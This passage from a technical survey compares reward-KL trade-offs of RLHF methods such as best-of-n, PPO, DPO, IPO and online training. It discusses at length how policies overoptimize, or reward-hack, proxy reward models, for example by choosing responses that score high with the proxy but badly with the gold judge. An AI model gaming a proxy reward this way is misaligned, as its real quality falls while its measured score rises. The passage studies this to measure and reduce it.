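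Rewind-and-repeat has a worse curve because it treats all acceptable responses alike and never returns the others. But it can use less compute. With continuous rewards, it matches the win rate of best-of-n when w = 2/(n + 1), which takes (n + 1)/2 draws on average. Matching best-of-16 takes an average of 8.5 draws instead of 16, though the KL rises from 1.84 to 2.14 nats. The number of draws per prompt has no upper limit, so an application with a strict time limit would need to stop early, which changes the policy.

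Its KL is also easy to estimate. If the procedure stops at draw k, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(k − 1), or zero if k = 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, so a researcher can place the method on a plot by recording the number of draws.

### How preference data limits the gain

The ceiling for proxy reward keeps rising with KL for normally distributed rewards, but gold reward also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that includes the number of preference comparisons, M. They model gold rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and let p be the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For any policy that knows the gold rewards only through the comparisons,

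gold reward gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is the ceiling for normal rewards. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even perfect knowledge of those responses could not raise the gain above the expected maximum of that many normal draws. The researchers also construct datasets and proxies whose gains grow as √min{log M, KL}, the same rate as the upper limit, so the limit grows at the right rate.

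Extra preference data therefore has quickly diminishing returns. If pM is 1,000, the second limit is 3.90σ and becomes binding at about 7.6 nats. Ten times as much data raises the limit to 4.45σ, a 14% improvement, and adds only 2.3 nats of useful KL. The assumption of independent rewards is strong because it means a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models are useful largely because they generalize to new responses.

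The experiments test whether the dependence on M holds in a more realistic setting. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers measured the highest gold reward each proxy could produce, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192 or tilting over a range of β. They fitted a straight line to these peaks against √log M, using ten dataset sizes in each setting. The table gives the R² of each fit.

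| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | No noise | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | No noise | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | No noise | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The fits for best-of-n and tilting are almost identical. This shows that the same law describes how both methods benefit from data, but R² does not measure how high each method peaks. The researchers approximated tilting by reweighting each prompt's sampled responses instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, so the result excludes the optimization errors that PPO would add.

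The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which gave R² values of 0.571 and 0.803 in the first best-of-n setting. They distinguish √log M from log M much less well, because the two functions are almost linearly related over this range of M. √log M had an R² of 0.992 and log M had 0.990 in that setting, and log M fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests did favor √log M for the two larger proxies without label noise. The experiments focused on the amount of data, so they are weaker evidence for the KL part of the law.

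### Sampling cost and proxy errors

Best-of-64 generates 64 responses for every answer, while a policy trained with PPO or DPO generates one. A reward–KL plot does not show this difference. Gui and colleagues consider the extra sampling a substantial drawback and propose training a model to imitate best-of-n. The trained model needs its own point on the plot because it may not match the best-of-n policy exactly.

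A policy on the ceiling for proxy reward can also earn very little gold reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a reference policy that gives a bad response with a small probability ε. Good responses earn 0 from both the gold and proxy judges, while bad responses earn −1 from the gold judge but a positive reward from the proxy.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the proxy gives bad responses a reward of 1. The proxy's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy is only 0.004, so it looks accurate in a routine check. But the tilted policy at β = 0.1 gives a bad response 96% of the time. It earns the highest possible proxy reward for its KL, while its average gold reward is −0.96, compared with −0.001 for the reference policy. Best-of-n also picks a bad response whenever one appears among its candidates, which happens for 63% of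 prompts at n = 1,000.

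## What published frontiers say about PPO, DPO and related methods

No method achieves the highest reward at equal KL in every published frontier. DPO clearly beat PPO in the 2023 paper that introduced it, but another paper from the same year found DPO less efficient than PPO. A more controlled 2024 experiment kept the loss the same and changed only the training data. Training on fresh samples from the current policy gave better results at equal KL than training on a fixed dataset.

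### DPO and PPO on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on a task where they knew the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review with positive sentiment. A pretrained sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labeled the preference data, so the continuation with the higher probability of being positive was always labeled as preferred.

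The experiment had 22 training runs. PPO runs used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The other runs used simpler baselines, such as supervised fine-tuning on the winning continuations. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured average true reward and whole-response KL on test prompts.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL, and the paper states that it strictly dominates PPO. DPO also beat PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. One of the two implementations of this true-reward PPO was an off-the-shelf version from the TRLX library, and the other normalized the rewards and used settings that had been tuned further.

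### Why PPO lost even with the true reward

A flawed reward model could explain why ordinary PPO fell behind DPO, but not why true-reward PPO did, because true-reward PPO trained on the same reward that the vertical axis shows. If it had fully optimized its objective, it would have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, and DPO could at best have matched it.

DPO also had less information. Its training data recorded only which of two continuations scored higher, while true-reward PPO received the scores themselves.

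Network size doesn't explain the gap either. DPO reached better points with the same GPT-2-large model, so the network could represent better policies than PPO found. The shortfall must therefore come from PPO's optimization, which depends on the number of samples, gradient noise, the learning rate and other settings. Ziegler and colleagues had closed most of a similar gap by training longer.

The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize on a small task with clean labels, but much weaker evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would perform on a larger task. Each setting had only one run, so the plot can't show how much the results depend on the random seed.

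### DPO with online data

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) ranks the two methods in the opposite order. It introduces P3O, a relative of PPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant can still change PPO's updates, because PPO trains a value function to predict the level of reward. P3O draws two responses to each prompt and uses the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels.

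This comparison used an online version of DPO, which sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and used a reward model to label the winner. P3O, PPO and DPO therefore all optimized the same learned reward, which was also plotted on the vertical axis.

On Reddit summarization with a 6-billion-parameter policy, DPO could reach a higher reward than PPO but had a higher KL at the same reward. P3O had the best reward–KL frontier. DPO's KL was about 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward, but the paper gives no equivalent figure for DPO against PPO.

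On dialogue, P3O dominated PPO and DPO for policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters, with rewards 0.1 to 0.3 higher. The plots compare one version of P3O with PPO and another with DPO, so they don't compare PPO and DPO directly.

The paper suggests that DPO may reach its final policy inefficiently. PPO and P3O aim to improve the objective with every update, while DPO moves toward a target policy with no guarantee that the intermediate policies achieve a good reward for their KL. This could affect the curves, because they consist of checkpoints taken every 500 training steps.

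DPO's extra KL may also have reduced the quality of its responses. In a comparison of each method's highest-reward dialogue checkpoints, DPO's responses beat P3O's 49.5% of the time according to the reward model, but only 45.4% according to GPT-4. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time.

### The same loss with online and offline data

The original DPO and PPO differ in both their loss and their data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In their 2024 study of online and offline methods, Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of data by training IPO both online, on pairs sampled from the current policy, and offline, on pairs from an existing dataset. IPO adjusts the policy until its log-ratio, log(π/ρ), is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one by a fixed amount.

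An 11-billion-parameter model relabeled the offline dataset with gold preferences, and the online method's proxy preference model was then trained on the same labels. Both methods therefore started with the same preference information. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

The online method generally had a higher gold win rate at equal KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena comparisons. Both methods overoptimized, with win rates that rose and then fell as KL increased.

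#### Testing explanations for the gap

Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, the researchers saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Shuffling them removed most of the advantage, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where offline training came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did little harm. This suggests that on most of the datasets it matters whether the policy trains on each pair while it is still likely to write similar responses.

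Training offline on better responses did not close the gap either. The researchers built an offline dataset from the outputs of the final online policies, which had high win rates, but training on it improved only slightly on the starting policy. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, which makes the data similar to that at the beginning of an online run.

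The gap also appeared without IPO's loss. With fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, but the two performed about equally on the Chatbot Arena data.

Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. KLs are not directly comparable across policy sizes, because each size had its own reference policy.

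These experiments are stronger evidence for online training than for PPO, which the researchers chose not to test because it has no natural offline version.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC on Reddit summarization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

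For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with weak regularization often peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KLs than the larger ones at the same β, and performed worse. DPO and SLiC showed the same pattern in a smaller dialogue test with a Gemma 2 model.

Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 3 percentage points. A small drop between two checkpoints could be noise, but similar declines across methods and model sizes are harder to explain as noise.

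The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fit these curves, with GPT-4 win rate in place of gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL fit about as well as the formula, so the results don't establish that both kinds of training follow the same law.

#### How offline losses leave the policy unconstrained

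Overoptimization is possible because many policies have the same loss on a finite set of comparisons. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues illustrates this with three responses, A, B and C, and two conflicting comparisons. A beats B in one comparison and loses to B in the other, and C appears in neither.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, whatever the probability of C. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B has a KL of 0.41 nats. One that gives A and B 1% each and C the remaining 98% has the same loss but a KL of 0.99 nats, and it earns less reward if C is a bad response.

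A DPO run's own metrics can therefore look good while its responses get worse. Within each model size, the researchers found no clear relationship between win rate and how accurately a policy classified preference pairs. Tang and colleagues' online–offline study similarly found that offline policies classified the preference dataset more accurately than online ones but wrote worse responses. Choosing a checkpoint requires sampling and judging responses from each candidate.

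#### Differences between DPO, IPO and SLiC

All three methods use the quantity

z = β × [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response].

Their losses are log(1 + exp(−z)) for DPO, (z − 1)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − z) for SLiC. IPO's loss is lowest at z = 1 and SLiC's stops falling there, but DPO's keeps falling as z grows. If the same response always wins a comparison, increasing the difference in log-ratios always lowers DPO's loss, while at β = 0.1 IPO's loss is lowest when the difference is exactly 10.

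The same β can lead to different KLs, which is one reason a frontier must show measured KL. In the 2024 experiments, IPO generally ended at lower KLs than DPO for the same β. The largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization, possibly because its KL stayed too low for its win rate to fall much.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared whole curves and found that DPO, IPO, SLiC and several new variants had similar trade-offs between KL and performance, although the best β differed between them. Performance on a summarization task was also similar once they tuned β for each loss. An apparent advantage for one offline loss at a fixed β may therefore disappear after tuning.

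### Reducing overoptimization in offline training

In 2025, researchers tried to reduce overoptimization by changing how much each offline pair contributes to the loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from the behavior of the DPO loss near the reference policy. If d is the difference between the two log-ratios, then for small d

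loss ≈ log 2 − βd/2 + β²d²/8.

The second term rewards the policy for separating the two responses, and the third penalizes it for separating them too much. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the third term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL, so the term acts like a real KL penalty. If the pairs come from a fixed dataset, the third term constrains the policy only on the responses in that dataset.

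IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by the product of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) for its two responses, up to a maximum, so pairs that the current policy is unlikely to generate count for less. These weights tend to shrink during training, which slows learning and has an effect similar to early stopping.

Tests of IS-DPO on Reddit summarization used Llama 3.2 3B, a reward model as the gold judge, and three seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data, then declined. IS-DPO avoided the decline and settled at a KL of about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, it had a higher KL than the other methods but also a higher win rate.

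This is evidence that reweighting can improve an offline frontier. The comparison included only offline methods, so it can't show whether reweighting closes the gap with online training or PPO.

### Newer online methods

Several recent papers compare PPO with other online methods. KLQ, which Brown and colleagues introduced in August 2025, trains a function that predicts the value of each possible next token. They write this value as

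τ log(π/ρ) + V,

where τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty and V is the predicted value of the text so far. Fitting the function to observed rewards therefore changes the policy too.

KLQ and PPO produced nearly identical reward–KL curves, which is unsurprising because KLQ's updates provably match those of a modified version of PPO. However, the experiment used 1-billion-parameter policies and few repeated runs, so it can't rule out a modest difference.

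In the 2026 frontier by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO falls short of the ceiling, which again suggests incomplete optimization. GRPO also falls short, but its usual k3 penalty could contribute to the gap. Two other 2026 papers report gains for RGPO and DAR, but these results don't settle how either method compares with PPO. The RGPO result is based on three seeds, and the horizontal axis in the DAR plot combines two KL divergences.

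### Policies trained to imitate best-of-n

A policy trained to imitate best-of-n can approach best-of-n's position on the frontier while generating only one response per query. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains such a policy by minimizing a weighted average of two KLs, one from the trained policy to best-of-n and the other in the reverse direction. Using both discourages the policy from writing responses that best-of-n would rarely return and from omitting responses that best-of-n often returns.

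They tested the method on news summarization with a T5 model. They estimated each response's rank by comparing its reward with those of 16 responses from the reference policy. With equal weights on the two KLs, training reduced both, and the policy's responses ranked about as high as when training minimized only the KL from the trained policy to best-of-n.

Choosing a large n from the start makes the target harder to estimate, so the researchers also developed an iterative version. It trains the policy to imitate best-of-2, uses the trained policy as the new source of samples, and repeats. Applying best-of-2 to a policy that already matches best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024.

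Because the starting point changes each round, adding up the per-round KLs understates the KL from the original reference policy. By the best-of-n formula, each round adds 0.19 nats measured from the previous policy, or 1.93 nats over ten rounds, but best-of-1,024 has a KL of 5.93 nats from the original reference policy. The plot has to measure KL from that original policy throughout.

Sessa and colleagues measured KL from the original reference policy. Their iterative runs, which imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 in each round, had essentially the same trade-off between KL and average log rank as single-stage runs with n = 4, 8 and 16. The single-stage runs stopped improving early, while the iterative ones continued along the same curve to higher KL.

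The average log rank also provides a check on how well a policy imitates best-of-n. For perfect best-of-n with no ties, it equals −1/n, so a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-16 should have an average log rank of −0.0625 at a KL of 1.84 nats. A lower value at that KL shows that the imitation is imperfect.

"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" also reports that J-BOND, a practical version of its method, had a better reward–KL trade-off than standard reinforcement learning on Google's Gemma models. If both methods used the same reward, J-BOND's advantage would again mean that reinforcement learning had not reached its own optimum.

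### Why the comparisons disagree

The main comparisons differ in their training data and vertical axes as well as their methods:

| Study | Methods | Training data | Policy size (parameters) | Vertical axis | Result at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | DPO, PPO | Offline for DPO, online for PPO | GPT-2-large | True reward | DPO higher |
| *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2023 | P3O, PPO, DPO | Online | 1 and 6 billion | Proxy reward | P3O highest; DPO below PPO |
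| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | IPO | Online and offline | 770 million in main test | Gold win rate | Online generally higher |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2025 | IS-DPO, other offline methods | Offline | 3 billion | Gold win rate | IS-DPO higher |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | KLQ, PPO | Online | 1 billion | Proxy reward | No clear difference |

The results of the two 2023 papers conflict most directly on DPO and PPO. The change from offline to online DPO probably does not explain the conflict, because Tang and colleagues' results suggest that online data should have helped DPO. The change from true reward to proxy reward is not a convincing explanation either, because in each paper the researchers trained at least one version of PPO on the reward they plotted.

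That leaves the task and the quality of PPO's training as more likely causes. Writing a positive film review is a narrow task with an exact reward, while summarization uses a learned reward and a much larger model. Both papers used PPO code based on TRLX, but results from the same library can vary with the settings. PPO must have been well below its optimum on the film reviews. If it came closer to its optimum on summarization, that alone could have reversed the order.

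The type of reward matters more when a comparison includes an offline method, because a proxy-reward plot favors methods that train on the proxy. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a gold judge, but their results may depend on how well their proxy represented that judge.

The range of KL that a study covers can also determine which method appears better. Suppose method A has a gold reward gain of s − 0.25s², and method B has a gain of 0.8s − 0.1s², where s is the square root of KL. At 1 nat, A leads by 0.75 to 0.70. At 4 nats, B leads by 1.20 to 1.00, and at 16 nats, A has lost its entire gain while B is at its peak of 1.60. The curves cross at about 1.8 nats, so A would look better in a study that stayed below that point and B in one that stayed above it.

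Published experiments cover different KL ranges. The 2023 DPO paper used target KLs of up to 12 nats for PPO, while IS-DPO settled at about 30 nats in the 2025 experiment. A result from one range may not hold in the other, especially for methods that overoptimize.

### Benchmark comparisons that do not match KL

Many comparisons of PPO and DPO report only which final model gives better responses. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it doesn't show which method achieves higher reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

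In the 2023 DPO paper, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. On Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

These tests used the best sampling temperature for each method, which was often 0, so their results can't be placed on a frontier using KLs measured at temperature 1.

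A weak baseline can distort a benchmark too. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO performed similarly or better. These results provide little evidence about how a well-trained PPO model would perform. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) addressed this problem by focusing on improving PPO's implementation.

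Using the same β does not ensure that methods are compared at the same KL. Nguyen and colleagues found on summarization that IS-DPO and DPO can reach very different KLs at the same β. In dialogue tests at β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Without measured KLs for the dialogue models, we cannot tell whether the 2.9-point gain comes from a better frontier or from a different position on the same one.

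## How PPO and best-of-n spend KL

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to gain the same gold reward, and it reaches a much higher KL before overoptimization begins. The main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimized the same reward models with both methods and tracked the gold reward.

### A reward model in place of human judges

The experiment used the same setting as InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The prompts covered a broad range of tasks, and every policy started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

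The 6-billion-parameter gold judge scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n and PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments that varied it. Afterward, the researchers shifted each reward scale so that the initial policy's average reward was zero.

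Their sample outputs show how selection can exploit a weak proxy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34.

The same example shows that the gold judge makes mistakes too. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold judge, not any mismatch between the gold judge and what people want.

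### Two fitted curves

The researchers described gold reward as a function of d, the square root of KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the size of the change, so d behaves roughly like a distance. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold reward gain = d(α − βd)

PPO: gold reward gain = d(α − β log d).

For both methods, α sets how quickly gold reward rises and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Each method has its own fitted α and β, which depend on the proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient β in the training objective.

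Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain returns to zero | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The paper labels a chart of predicted maximum best-of-n scores with α/(2β), but that expression gives the position of the peak. The peak's height is α²/(4β).

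Some invented values show how different the curves can be. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.00 at 4 nats and is back to zero at 16 nats. With α = 0.42 and β = 0.14, the PPO curve peaks at almost the same gain, 1.03, but at 55 nats. At 16 nats, PPO has a gain of 0.90 and is still improving. A KL limit that is safe for PPO could therefore be far too loose for best-of-n.

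Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL. The curve also accurately predicted the gold rewards they later measured up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The PPO curve has weaker support. The researchers fitted it to the low-KL part of each run and checked how well it predicted the rest, but they had already seen full runs when they chose its form. The curve also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at very low KL. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

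A good fit does not prove that KL itself determines when gold reward peaks. *RePO* (2025), which trains without a reference policy, replaces KL in the same scaling law with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses, and the law still fits win rates well.

### How the proxy affects the peak

Larger proxies had a lower β under both methods, so overoptimization was weaker. For PPO, only β had to change with proxy size, and a single value of α worked throughout. Since the KL at PPO's peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small improvement in the proxy can raise it substantially. In the invented example, lowering each method's β by 10% moves PPO's peak from 55 nats to 106 and the best-of-n peak from 4 nats to 4.9.

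Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one form, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a response whose proxy reward is 2 points above the mean has a gold reward only 1 point above the mean on average, because noise accounts for the other point. This lowers α, but gold reward still rises with proxy reward.

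This kind of noise therefore can't explain why gold reward eventually falls. The researchers attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve gold reward over one pass, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

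Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. With only two sizes tested, a trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained creative-writing policies with online DPO, using language models as judges. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings,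 the policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating.

That result may partly reflect the choice of gold judge, which also answered immediately. When a different model compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from models trained with the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

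### Why PPO uses more KL

In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates that PPO uses roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' plots. The plots calculate best-of-n's KL with a formula that gives an upper bound, so exact values could only widen the gap.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method searches. Best-of-n always samples from the initial policy, so it stays close to that policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Each PPO update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so the changes accumulate. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

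We would expect KL to grow quadratically with the number of steps if successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction, because the distance d then grows linearly and KL is d². If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and KL would grow only linearly.

These growth rates don't fully explain the gap, because they relate KL to samples and training steps rather than to reward. A method could accumulate KL quickly and still reach the highest proxy reward possible at that KL, but PPO evidently did not. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n achieves a little over 90% of the largest gain possible at its KL. A policy that needs ten times as much KL for the same gain achieves only about 30% of the largest gain possible at its KL.

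The missing KL penalty is one likely reason PPO drifts so far from its starting policy. Without it, the training objective contains only proxy reward, so a change that adds 5 nats of KL and a tiny amount of reward still counts as an improvement. PPO's limit on the size of each update slows the drift but does not pull the policy back. The experiments mostly used default PPO settings, and the paper warns that other settings could produce different trends.

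#### Replications with other models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold judge had 7 billion, and their main experiments added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. They reproduced the qualitative results for both best-of-n and PPO. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. Most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, and the plots stop there.

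The difference between 8.4 and 150 nats is consistent with the original finding, but it doesn't measure the gap precisely. Coste and colleagues note that the two KL scales differ partly because they calculated KL differently for each method.

They also showed that a better proxy can prevent the decline in gold reward. They trained five copies of the proxy with different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five rewards or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. PPO still overoptimized somewhat unless they added a small KL penalty.

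*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of gold reward under PPO with a third family of models, averaged over three seeds. The 2026 plot by Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirms the gap in proxy reward for GRPO as well as PPO, but it does not show whether overoptimization also takes more KL under GRPO. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results can't show this either.

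### Gold reward plotted against proxy reward

The curves for PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when proxy reward replaces KL on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues made this plot because both methods directly optimize proxy reward. Much of the difference between the original curves therefore comes from how much KL each method uses to raise proxy reward, rather than from how much gold reward it achieves at a given proxy reward.

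The curves still differ in two ways. Early in training, PPO has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward. Later, PPO's gold reward reaches a higher peak. Someone who cares about peak gold reward and not about drift might therefore prefer PPO, even though best-of-n uses KL far more efficiently.

Proxy reward does not completely determine gold reward, even for a single algorithm. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) compared two ways of applying a KL penalty in a variant of GRPO. After 1,200 steps, the runs had similar proxy rewards, but one had a much higher gold reward.

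### What a KL penalty changes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO increased the proxy reward at a given KL, but not the gold reward. At the same proxy reward, the penalized runs still had a much higher KL than best-of-n.

The extra proxy reward therefore came with no extra gold reward. The penalized policies were closer to the ceiling for proxy reward and had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers left the penalty out of their other PPO runs for this reason. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the higher proxy reward implies a penalized run learns a different policy, so two runs with equal gold reward and equal KL may still generalize differently.

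The KL penalty's effect on gold reward resembled early stopping. Without a penalty, KL keeps growing and the policy follows the curve of gold reward against KL past its peak. A strong enough penalty makes KL level off, so the policy settles at one point on the same curve. Stopping an unpenalized run at that KL would give about the same gold reward.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

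#### Evidence from penalty sweeps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports results that fit the early-stopping account but don't test it directly. Human ratings were highest with a KL penalty coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. If the penalty acts like early stopping, a coefficient of 0 would let the policy go past its peak, and a coefficient of 2 would stop it too soon. But the paper plots ratings against the coefficient, so readers can't tell whether policies at the same KL were equally good.

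Coste and colleagues similarly found that a penalty could eliminate overoptimization of a single noisy proxy, but only at a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. When they combined five proxies using their more conservative methods, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance.

Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the account. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preference labels and judging the results. All runs used early stopping, based on win rate during training. If a penalty did nothing more than stop a run early, it should have added little here, yet the tuned penalty gave a higher win rate at every model size:

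| Policy size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty, early stopping | Tuned KL penalty, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

These results do not contradict Gao and colleagues outright. The comparison did not match policies by KL, and trying several penalty coefficients gave the penalized method more chances to do well. The penalty was also part of the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. Still, the differences of 4 to 9 percentage points suggest that a penalty can be worth using even when early stopping is available.

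Raychev and colleagues varied the regularization coefficient in online DPO from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest regularization gave the highest gold rating. The runs in this test lasted only 260 steps, so the policies may not have reached the point where gold reward falls. Smoothing also made some of the recorded KLs negative, and the researchers state that the plot does not establish a precise frontier.

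#### Moving the reference policy

The gold frontier can depend on how the penalty is applied. Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, which replace the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy, usually every 200 steps. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and plotted gold reward against KL from the initial policy. Reference resets gave a better curve than any fixed penalty coefficient they tried.

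This is surprising because, in theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker fixed penalty. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), where β is now the penalty coefficient. After k rounds, the combined factor is proportional to exp(k × reward/β), the same as for one round with a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore give the same policy as a single run at 0.06.

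The equivalence holds only if training finds the exact optimum each time. The actual runs reached similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets achieved much higher gold reward. Gradually weakening a fixed penalty also helped, but less than resets did.

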